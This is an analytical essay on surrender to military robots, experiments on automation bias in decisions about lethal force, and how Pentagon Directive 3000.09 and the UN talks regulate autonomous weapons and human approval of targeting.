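A soldier will surrender to a robot only if he believes that surrendering will stop it. An operator can convey peaceful intentions through a robot that can't speak, as the rescue of 77-year-old Antonina Horuzha near Lyman on 25 April 2026 shows. To avoid frightening her, rescuers covered the robot with a blanket that bore a message inviting her to get on, according to a Third Army Corps statement quoted in *Ukrainian ground robot evacuates woman, 77, from grey zone* (Batiuk, 2026). Horuzha climbed on. The operation took four hours under the threat of shelling, according to Euromaidan Press' *Grandma, get on*.

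The message worked because she could learn from it that somebody had seen her, that they knew she was a civilian, and what they wanted her to do. She could not have learned this from the vehicle alone. Military Times (2026) reports that she noticed the blanket on the robot before the words. Without the blanket, she would have seen a tracked machine coming straight at her in an area where such machines also carry bombs.

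Her trust is hard to generalise from, because she had little to lose. *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a BBC interview in which she recalled thinking that she would lie down among the trees "and that would be it". Three other civilians followed drones to safety on foot that day. But a Russian soldier has better reason to be suspicious, since the Ukrainian army sends robots with 30 kilograms of explosive as well as robots with blankets.

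The message also has to be honest. If an army wrote "Follow me and live" on a bomb and detonated it among the men who obeyed, it would commit perfidy, the crime of killing enemies by betraying their trust in the protection of the law. Everyone who heard of the attack would also learn to shoot at the next robot with a message.

People may also misjudge whether a person is operating the robot. Euronews' *Elderly woman rescued by autonomous robot near Ukraine frontline* (2026) called the vehicle autonomous, while Wilkins described it as remote-controlled. If a news organisation with time to check can get this wrong, a frightened man in a cellar can too. A soldier who believes that no human is watching has little reason to hold up a sign. Armies that want surrenders should therefore make it obvious that a person is watching, with a loudspeaker through which the operator can talk or, failing that,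 a printed sign that says so and explains how to surrender.

### A wounded man in a stairwell

In every capture so far, people controlled the weapons and could stop them. A machine that selects its own targets would have to recognise a surrender itself, or leave that to a supervisor who may have only seconds to decide. Sharkey argued in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that robots lack the sensing and vision processing to recognise wounded or surrendering fighters. Software can now spot two raised hands in good light without difficulty, but injury is harder to recognise because it has no standard signal.

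Wood (2025) replies that such critics misread what distinction requires. The wording of Article 41 gives this reply some support. It protects people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as out of the fight, so it has never required soldiers to detect every injury. A soldier who fires at a shape in a doorway and later learns that the man was already dying has not necessarily broken the law.

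A hypothetical case can test both positions. A man sits on the landing of a dark stairwell with his back to the wall, a bullet wound in his thigh and a rifle across his knees. A robot that is permitted to attack armed people in the building comes round the corner below him.

Suppose first that the wounded soldier is awake and able to shoot. He hasn't surrendered, and a wound alone doesn't protect him. An infantryman could lawfully fire on him, so the robot's failure to detect the blood makes no legal difference, and Wood's side of the argument is right here.

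Now suppose he has passed out. He is hors de combat, but the thermal camera shows the same warm seated shape with the same long object. An infantryman who came round the corner and fired at once might also be excused. But one who took a few seconds would see the man's head hanging and get no answer to a shout, and would then have to hold fire. If the software has no category for "unconscious", it will never identify him as unconscious, however long the camera is on him. His protection would then depend on whether a supervisor noticed his condition and stopped the gun.

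In a third version he is awake, pushes the rifle down the stairs and raises one hand, because his other arm is broken. Any human observer would clearly recognize this as surrender. Software trained to recognize surrender from pictures of men with both hands up might miss it, and might even classify the falling rifle as a threat.

The critics are right about the second and third versions. The law doesn't demand perfect recognition, but a commander who sends a robot into a building after a firefight can foresee wounded men on the stairs. What the attacker "should" recognise ought to depend on what a reasonable commander would have equipped the robot to notice, not on what its software registered.

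*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) argues that the time between a weapon's launch and its impact matters. This is a good answer to defenders of such weapons, who can point out that artillery shells don't recognise surrender either and that armies use them lawfully every day. A shell is in the air for less than a minute or two, so few people have the chance to surrender to it. A robot that patrols a stairwell for an hour will meet people who have had plenty of time to surrender, and some whom it has wounded. If its commander knows that it will fire on them and still orders it to clear the building, the order comes very close to the denial of quarter that Article 40 forbids. This is a more serious charge than an occasional mistake about who is a fighter.

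On the landing, it would help if the robot were designed to hold fire on anyone who is sitting, lying down or not moving until a person has looked and approved the shot. Fighters would soon learn to sit down and wait for the robot so they could attack it. The ban on perfidy covers feigning injury to kill, injure or capture people, but not to wreck equipment, so fighters could legally use the trick to destroy the robot. The army would lose some robots this way, and it would have to keep its soldiers far enough behind the robot that a fighter who was pretending could not shoot them next.

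## Experiments on people who supervise machines that recommend force

If a robot needs an operator's approval to shoot a man, his life may depend on whether the operator overrules the software when it is wrong. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, such as shooting a civilian because the software labelled him a fighter, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a gunman because the software raised no alert.

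People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

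Only a few experiments have asked people to make decisions about force with a machine's help. In one, the software had no detectable influence on their decisions. In another, people reversed most of the decisions that a robot disputed. Much of the difference probably comes from how sure the participants were of what they had seen.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

The most realistic set-up was a 2023 pilot study in Australia, which Molloy, Huybers and colleagues describe in *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield*. Role players acted out scenes in front of a camera on a disabled remote weapon. Software labelled what the camera saw, and an operator watching a screen decided whether to press a disabled firing button. The team also warned that such software can fail to recognise a rifle painted in an unusual colour.

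The pilot had too many uncontrolled differences between scenes, so in 2024 the team replaced the live actors with filmed clips and the weapon controls with a mouse. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner 500 metres from a checkpoint, covering soldiers on a reconnaissance mission in an area where civilians also carried weapons. The gunner could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

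Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached a soldier or walked past one. The stranger produced a rifle or another gun in half of the clips the team had filmed, and a camera or a phone in the other half. Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and words that imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial object-recognition program. Some of these labels were wrong.

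Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. After testing the first 54 trainees, the researchers suspected that the picture was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 percent, but the labels still made no significant difference.

The blurred round was too small to be conclusive. Each of its two series of clips produced about 162 decisions, or 54 for each kind of label, so a gap of 15 percentage points between correct and incorrect labels could easily be due to chance. The study therefore rules out a very large effect, but not a smaller one that would still matter to an army.

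The object the stranger was holding made a much bigger difference. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, estimate that when a stranger in military clothing was incorrectly labelled, trainees made the correct decision 94 percent of the time if he had a rifle but only 32 percent if he had a camera. In the blurred clips, the figure for the camera was 20 percent. Most trainees shot the man with the camera, and the researchers think its unusual shape was to blame. There is no sign that a correct label helped most in these clips, though it should have.

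The same report nevertheless concludes that the trainees tended to hesitate before firing. It gives their success rates as 96 percent in clips that called for holding fire and 69 percent in clips that called for shooting. That can't be right if most trainees shot the man with the camera. The graph behind these figures sorts the results by what the trainees did, and the figures fit if they mean that 96 percent of decisions to hold fire were correct but only 69 percent of shots were. On that reading, the trainees fired in about two thirds of the clips, although only half called for it, and shot just over four in ten of the people who posed no threat. In the blurred clips, they shot slightly more than half of the people who posed no threat.

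Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees ignored the labels because the briefing had warned them about errors, or because people trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar program. The second explanation fits the camera better, because someone who is sure they see a weapon has no reason to check the label.

### Aggressive and conservative advice

Some programs recommend what to do about what is on the screen, as well as labeling it. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports an experiment in which cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of harming others. They made some decisions alone, some with an aggressive AI and some with a conservative one.

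The advice influenced the cadets' decisions in morally difficult cases. These cases had no agreed answer, so following the advice was not necessarily a mistake. But if the result holds for real operators, an army could change how often those operators attack by adjusting the software, without changing their orders.

The experiment also measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing what follows from one's actions. Psychologists often measure this implicitly, by asking people how long the gap between pressing a key and seeing the effect seemed, because the gap tends to seem shorter to people who feel in control. The cadets' implicit sense of agency was stronger in difficult cases than in easy ones, and they said they felt less responsible when working with either AI than when working alone.

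Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) then added time limits in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. At the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, 36 cadets and officers had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to carry out a drone attack, with and without advice. They attacked in 96 percent of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2 percent of those where it clearly was not, and 60 percent of the moral dilemmas. The researchers report that neither the advice nor the time limit had a significant effect on these decisions.

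Participants felt slightly less responsible when they decided with the AI or had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 75 on average when they decided alone and 69 with the AI. The shorter time limit lowered the average from 73 to 71. How responsible people feel does not determine who is to blame when they are wrong.

*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about an experiment with nearly the same design, looks more closely at bad advice, including AI suggestions that were obviously wrong. The AI made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but time pressure did not increase this effect. Participants also appeared to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made such mistakes.

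The Belgian experiments did not detect harm from time pressure in decisions about force, but some experiments on civilian tasks did. Salatino and colleagues describe one in which people used automated advice to assign unmanned vehicles to missions. Participants with 12 seconds to decide caught fewer of the program's errors than those with 25. In another, people searched X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or nine seconds. They did worse with the shorter time, with or without a program's help, and they accepted many of the program's wrong recommendations.

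### Three months with an adviser

Most participants in such experiments meet the software on the day of the test, whereas a soldier may work with the same system for years. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell and colleagues (2025) gave 62 American military cadets an adviser for three months of command exercises. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Both kinds of adviser gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats.

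At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war in which millions would die and chose one of five options. One option sacrificed all the soldiers to save all the civilians, one did the reverse, and three were compromises. The adviser then recommended in writing the option with the fewest total deaths, in which the deaths would fall on civilians, and the cadet chose again. Finally, the adviser recommended protecting civilians even if more soldiers died, and the cadet chose a third time.

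After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, including 20 of the 41 advised by the robot and ten of the 21 advised by a human. These shares are nearly equal, but the groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a real difference of 25 percentage points. Of the 30 who changed their answer, 28 changed it again after receiving the opposite advice, and 16 returned to their original answer.

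Some cadets objected to the robot as a moral adviser. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Very few said they were simply doing what the adviser wanted. Most explained their choices by the number of deaths or the duty to protect civilians. This suggests that an adviser can influence people by drawing their attention to one consideration, without their feeling that they have deferred to the adviser.

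The experiment had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds just because somebody asked again. This is unlikely to explain most of the changes, because everybody who changed after the second recommendation moved towards protecting civilians, as the adviser had recommended.

A second opinion could undo the first, which is mildly encouraging. But an operator at a gun usually gets only one recommendation, and a second one after the shot would come too late.

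### When to take over from a robot

In the experiments on shooting and bombing, nothing was hit unless the participant chose to attack. If a participant in the Brussels experiment ran out of time, the program went on to the next case. Under supervised autonomy, the weapon fires if the supervisor does nothing. The closest experiment to this involved an unarmed robot that kept driving unless somebody stepped in.

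In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. The participants were staff and doctoral students at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and at Monash University. Eleven were novices, eleven had some experience with robots or AI, and five were experts. Everyone watched the same recorded runs, in which the robot eventually got stuck or took a bad route. In each run, they could intervene once by marking a place for the robot to go. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see whether this helped.

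Novices stepped in earlier than more experienced people, who waited until nearer the point of failure, often because they expected the robot to recover on its own. The more experienced people's help increased the area that the robot explored, but the novices' help made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone. In one tunnel, the robot did better without human help. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of ten, about the same as the experts' 6.8, while people with intermediate experience rated theirs at only 4.2.

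Five experts is a very small sample. The statistical analysis also treats each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

The result also may not apply to weapons. Waiting to see whether a robot will correct itself works well when the worst outcome is a robot stuck against a wall, but an armed robot may shoot somebody while its supervisor waits. Experience with reliable software could therefore teach supervisors a habit that helps with driving but is dangerous when the robot can fire. Nobody in the study had to decide whether to wait or intervene with an armed robot, so this is only a reason to test supervisors of armed robots separately.

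### Random advice about whom to kill

The strongest evidence that people defer too much comes from a slightly older paper, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). It reports two experiments with 558 people in total: 135 university students and 423 Americans recruited online. Each participant flew 12 simulated drone missions.

On each mission, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, each marked to show whether the people in it were enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the participant said which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed half the time, at random. It had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its responses were random, and they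 received no feedback on their accuracy during the task.

When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answer. When it disagreed, they switched in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second, and reversed their decisions about whether to kill in 62 and 67 percent of cases. The often-quoted figure of "two thirds" is therefore the share of disputed decisions that participants changed, not the share of people who changed their minds. Participants changed only about one third of all decisions.

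A short formula gives the effect on accuracy. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right, $d$ the share of trials in which the robot disagrees, and $r$ the share of those disagreements in which the person switches. With only two possible answers, every switch turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong one into a right one. If the robot disagrees at random and people switch equally often in both cases, they lose $pdr$ right answers and gain $(1-p)dr$:

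$$\text{final accuracy} = p - pdr + (1-p)dr = p - (2p-1)\,d\,r.$$

Suppose that 70 percent of people's first answers are right, the robot disagrees half the time, and people switch in two thirds of disagreements. Out of 1,000 first answers, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. The robot disagrees with 350 of the right answers and 150 of the wrong ones. People then change about 233 answers from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right, which leaves about 567 right, or 57 percent.

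The University of California, Merced, where Holbrook works, reported a fall to about 50 percent. The paper's figures for final accuracy differ because they cover only the trials in which the robot disagreed, where $d$ equals one. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
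| Switched when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| The same, by the formula | 46% | 45% |
| Final answers right over all trials, estimated | 63% | 53% |

The students did better than the formula predicts, which makes sense because they were less likely to switch when their first answer was right. The online participants did worse than predicted, although the paper reports the same tendency for them, and it does not explain the discrepancy. In both groups, the damage over a whole set of missions was about half the damage in the disputed missions.

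### What good advice would do

Random advice is bound to hurt anyone who does better than chance and sometimes follows it. It cannot show what the same person would gain from a competent adviser. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the adviser is right, and suppose that its errors are unrelated to the person's. The person gains by switching when the adviser is right and they are wrong, and loses in the reverse case. If they switch at the same rate $r$ in both, then

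$$\text{final accuracy} = p + r\,[\,q(1-p) - p(1-q)\,] = p + r(q-p).$$

For random advice, $q$ is 0.5 and the person is again right 57 percent of the time. If the adviser is right 90 percent of the time, the same person, switching just as readily, is right 83 percent of the time. Someone who always ignores the adviser is right 70 percent of the time, so switching in two thirds of disagreements lowers accuracy when the advice is random but raises it with the better adviser.

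The participants' trust was also more reasonable than it looks. Those who switched had rated their confidence in their first answer at only about 50 out of 100. To someone that unsure, a machine said to analyse such images seems worth following. They could perhaps have noticed that its answers differed from theirs suspiciously often, but they didn't know how accurate their own answers were.

A different danger is that accurate software can reduce the total number of mistakes while making its operators worse at catching those that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a program that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If a program identifies 1,000 people and is right about 990 of them, the operator has to catch the other ten, but has learned from the 990 correct identifications not to look very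 hard.

Overall accuracy also counts killing a civilian and sparing a fighter as equal mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants were less willing to switch after identifying people as civilians than after identifying them as enemies. A single accuracy figure hides this reluctance, which protected civilians.

The formula also helps explain the Australian result. The trainees there could see the person while they decided, whereas Holbrook's participants had to remember a mark that had vanished in less than a second. People who trust what they see have a low $r$. Ignoring the software protects them from bad labels, but they also gain nothing from good ones. A warning that the software could be wrong probably doesn't fully explain the result, since Holbrook's robot told participants it could be wrong and they followed it anyway.

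An operator with a poor thermal camera in a dark building is probably more like Holbrook's participants than like the trainees who had a clear picture. If so, operators will rely on software most when they are least able to check it.

### Students, screens and imaginary deaths

Few participants resembled experienced operators. Of the 81 Australian trainees, four had been in combat, ten had operated a remote weapon, and 68 had played shooting games. Holbrook and colleagues tested memory for symbols rather than the ability to tell a weapon from a harmless object, and they acknowledge that their task "bears no resemblance" to real military methods of detecting threats.

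Military training may make people less deferential to machines. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task earlier. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, and they were less prone to automation bias. Holbrook's results may therefore overstate how often soldiers would defer to a machine.

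But the comparison doesn't show that training caused the difference. People weren't randomly assigned to West Point, so the cadets may have differed from the public before they arrived. Only 45 percent of the invited cadets took part. The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates what the study found, because the study didn't compare trained cadets with untrained ones.

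Cadets may also be poor substitutes for officers. To choose the moral dilemmas for *Split-Second Decisions*, according to its supplement, the researchers asked five officers to rate 128 situations and five others whether they would attack in the 55 hardest. They kept 15 in which at least one officer would attack. Overall, the officers chose to attack only 20 percent of the time. If Salatino and colleagues used the same dilemmas, as the matching design suggests, their participants attacked three times as often. The difference might come from experience, time pressure or the gamelike task, but it is too large to use cadets' attack rates as estimates for senior officers.

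It is harder to say how knowing the deaths were imaginary affected participants' behaviour. Holbrook's team showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and most took the task seriously, but none had to live with having killed a family. A real operator might be more careful because the deaths would be real, or quicker to fire because the soldiers in danger are friends.

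The share of people who are armed also matters. In the Australian clips, half of the strangers were armed threats. On a city street there may be one fighter among hundreds of residents, so an operator has much less reason to expect a weapon. The trainees' habit of shooting people who held cameras might weaken there, but even a weaker habit might kill more people because so many more are harmless.

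These experiments are good evidence that advice can sway decisions about force, especially when people are unsure, but they are a poor guide to how often this would happen in combat. To find out how often its operators will approve a wrong target, an army has to test them with its own software, on scenes with realistic numbers of civilians.

### Remedies, tested and untested

The Belgian researchers tested whether more time would help. Participants with 15 seconds felt slightly more responsible than those with four, but they were no less likely to follow bad advice. A longer interval before a robot fires is still worthwhile because it gives a veto time to reach the weapon, but it may not make the supervisor more willing to disagree.

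Making the machine less humanlike barely changed how often people switched their answers. Holbrook's online participants did so in 68 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid robot and 65 percent with a plain device that showed its answer in a text box. In the first experiment, it made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

Holbrook's participants made up their own minds before they saw the machine's advice, as is often suggested for operators, and still changed their answers in most cases where the machine disagreed. They might have changed them even more often if they had not answered first, but the experiments did not include a group that saw the advice first. Holbrook and colleagues propose going further, by requiring a period of thought before the advice appears or by showing the advice only to people who ask for it. Such measures have reduced overtrust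 in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but the researchers did not test them on decisions to kill.

Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing considerations, such as total deaths and civilian deaths, at the same time. Their experiment presented these considerations one after the other, so it does not show whether people would choose better if they saw both together. Jiang and colleagues suggest that robots should adapt to their supervisors' skill. Most of their participants also wanted the robot to ask for help when it was in trouble, which it never did in the experiment.

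Requiring a supervisor to approve each shot is more cautious than only letting the supervisor stop it. None of these experiments compared the two arrangements, so it is still unknown how much protection approval gives.

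## Who must authorise force under the Pentagon directive and the UN talks

Under Pentagon Directive 3000.09, a robot that fires only at people its operator has selected can usually enter service through ordinary procedures. If the robot selects people itself, senior officials must approve it twice, even when an operator is watching and can stop it. The directive's current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the 2012 original and binds only the Pentagon and its forces. At the UN talks in Geneva, governments have argued about international rules for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they agreed to start writing some.

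The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

### The directive's three classes

The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target:

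- A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

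A supervised weapon is therefore still an autonomous weapon, and adding a veto does not move it into a milder class.

In a semi-autonomous system, software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and guide the munition, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. Deciding is the only one of the six functions in a use of force that has to stay with a person.

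Weapons of every class must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. The primer also quotes a 2018 American government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon.

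Some flexibility is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down missiles at sea needs less supervision than one in a stairwell, but the phrase by itself rules out very little. A commander who sends a robot into an apartment block for 20 minutes has decided how, when, where and why to use it, but may never see the people it shoots. That order alone would not be meaningful human control, the standard most treaty supporters prefer.

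### One robot in three settings

Suppose the Pentagon wants to buy the tracked machine-gun robot from the apartment landing, and the maker offers it with three software settings.

In the first case, a soldier aims and fires by hand. The robot selects no targets, so it is at most a semi-autonomous weapon and needs no senior review. Lawyers must still review it, as they do any new American weapon.

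In the second case, the operator taps a figure on the screen and software keeps the gun aimed at that person. This is a semi-autonomous weapon. It is also exempt from senior review, but officials must document why it qualifies, before development and again before it enters service.

In the third case, the operator marks the building on a map and the robot chooses among the people inside, making it an autonomous weapon even if the operator has a veto. The directive exempts some supervised weapons from senior review, but only if they select "materiel targets". Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, explains that this is the military's term for equipment rather than people. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive and was later one of URSA's ethics advisers.

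| Setting | Who picks the person | Class | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual aim | operator | at most semi-autonomous | not needed |
| Automatic tracking | operator | semi-autonomous | not needed, if the robot has no autonomous mode |
| Automatic choice in a marked zone | software | autonomous, even with a veto | needed before development and before service |

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the third setting before formal development. The robot needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials must verify, among other things, that the robot keeps to the time and area its commander intended, that its design accounts for risks to people who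 are not targets, and that testers have tried it under realistic conditions.

The requirement applies once the robot has the third setting, even if no soldier has switched it on. According to Scharre, the 2023 text makes clear that a weapon with an autonomous mode needs review even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on whether anyone "intended" them to function autonomously. If a unit's orders forbid the third setting, an official could argue that nobody intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously are already in service as semi-autonomous ones "by doctrine and policy alone". The directive forbids commanders to exceed those limits without specific approval, but a commander under attack whose robot has lost its link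 could be tempted to turn on a setting that is already there, so leaving it out of the software would be safer.

An approved robot also needs a new review if its software, mission, targets, expected countermeasures or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials reviewed. A robot approved for the fenced perimeter of a desert base would need another review before it patrolled an inhabited district, even with the same software. This is one of the directive's most useful provisions for cities, because the same robot could make far more mistakes among residents than on a fenced base.

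A more worrying provision of the 2023 text lets a supervised weapon select materiel targets by itself to defend an unmanned vehicle, with no senior review. Scharre notes that the 2012 version would have required senior approval, and that the new exemption is not limited to sudden or massed attacks, unlike the one for defending crewed vehicles and bases. Its obvious use is shooting down drones, but Scharre also counts vehicles among the objects such a weapon may target, and vehicles often have people in them. On the wording alone, a robot at a checkpoint could select an approaching van by itself and fire unless its operator objected. The law of war protects a family in that van as much as a family on foot, but senior officials would have reviewed the robot only if it could select people on foot.

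### Does confirming count as selecting?

If the software in the second setting picks out a figure, draws a box around it and asks the operator to confirm, the robot is still semi-autonomous on the natural reading of the directive, and so avoids senior review. The glossary defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", which read alone could describe what the software did, but the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly lets software identify "potential targets" and cue them to the operator. The figure is only a potential target until the operator decides, so the operator selects the target by confirming it.

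An operator who approves everything still satisfies this definition by pressing the button. When a robot disagreed at random with Holbrook's participants, they reversed most of the disputed decisions, which suggests that an unsure operator might readily confirm a bad suggestion. The directive partly addresses this by requiring screens and controls that let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", and by requiring the armed forces to certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement. A robot with a poor screen would break these rules but still count as semi-autonomous, so the three senior officials would not examine it.

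A better question is whether the operator's approval makes a difference. During trials, testers could add people known to be civilians to the software's suggested targets and count how many the operators reject. If operators reject only one in ten, the software is doing most of the selecting, and the Pentagon should treat the robot as an autonomous weapon. The test would have to use realistic time limits and camera pictures, since an operator with a clear picture and a minute to spare may do much better than one under fire.

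The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of one model. Suppose a commander has watched five soldiers enter a house and orders the robot to shoot those five. They are arguably a specific group, which would make the robot semi-autonomous. An order to shoot anyone armed in the house describes a class, which would make it autonomous. Yet under either order, the robot must make nearly the same judgement about whether a person who appears at the door is a target. The more specific order does not protect a resident from the cellar if the robot mistakes them for one of the five. The distinction works better for a tank formation in open country, which rarely has civilians mixed in. Just Security also doubts that the Pentagon's classes are precise enough for different kinds of target groups.

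Target selection can even happen before the robot is involved. Headquarters software might combine drone video with other intelligence and send the operator a location to fire at. The operator then aims by hand, so the robot stays in the first row of the table. The directive does not apply to software that is not part of a weapon. CSIS proposes to define an autonomous weapon as any agent, including software that directs other weapons, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. CSIS expects this to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. But the definition would still exclude a program that only advises the person who fires, although the program might have more influence than that person on who dies.

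### What the gun may do when the link fails

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) stated that if communications failed or degraded, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 text that replaced it omits this explicit rule.

The omission probably changes less than it seems to. A robot designed to look for new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it still needs senior approval before it may shoot people. The old rule also allowed exceptions, which required the same kind of senior review. Under the current text, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the commander's intended limits must end it or get further input from its operator. A robot without a link can't get that input, so it would have to end the engagement.

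Even so, engineers could follow the 2012 sentence directly, but now they have to piece the rule together from several provisions. The Pentagon should restore that sentence in the new version. The directive already lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must plan for, and both are common in cities.

Neither version requires the gun to lock when the link fails. Suppose the operator selects a gunman at the end of a corridor and the link then drops. The man steps behind a wall, puts down his rifle and comes back with his hands up. The 2012 rule would not stop the robot from firing, because an operator had selected him, but the law of war forbids attacking anyone the attacker should recognise as surrendering. Unlike a missile two seconds from impact, a robot can wait, so in a building its gun should lock whenever the link fails, even if the operator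 has already chosen a target.

### Waivers, secrecy and pressure for speed

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exclusion, but another part of the directive still requires a legal review.

Congress has tightened its own oversight since then. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver, explain changes to the directive within 30 days and report annually through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The public learns much less. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that the Pentagon said it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and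 limited use of waivers, and pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in using armed drones.

Political pressure in 2026 has been towards fewer restrictions. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

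In a letter about the rewrite, US senator Gallego (2026) quoted NSPM-11's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. He also warned that the United States could lose the use of allies' bases and airspace after an accident, and that an adversary might cause one by manipulating a system the Pentagon had rushed into use.

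CSIS argues that endless caution is "not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from autonomous weapons in combat, and that American forces should start experimenting in their own exercises. The directive already leaves room for this, because it defines fielding as operational use, as distinct from tests, exercises and experiments, and requires the first senior review only before formal development. The Pentagon can therefore test an early design on a training range without weakening the review that protects people in cities.

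### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. It works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

The group agreed in its 2023 report that countries should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. A 2025 version of the draft text adds a general requirement of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the word the Americans prefer, with "control", the word supporters of a treaty prefer. "Context-appropriate" leaves about as much room for interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels".

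American policy already includes some of these limits. Scharre reads the 2023 directive as forbidding the Pentagon to field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But limits on area and time do not protect residents by themselves. The robot in its third setting could be confined to one building for 20 minutes and still shoot a family there. The limit on target types matters most to the people in the building, above all whether it excludes human beings.

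The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, called in 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would permit others only if they target objects that are military by nature, operate where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and are supervised closely enough for people to intervene in time. These rules would ban the robot's third setting but allow the second, because in that setting an operator picks the individual. They would also end the exemption that might let a supervised gun select a van in an inhabited street.

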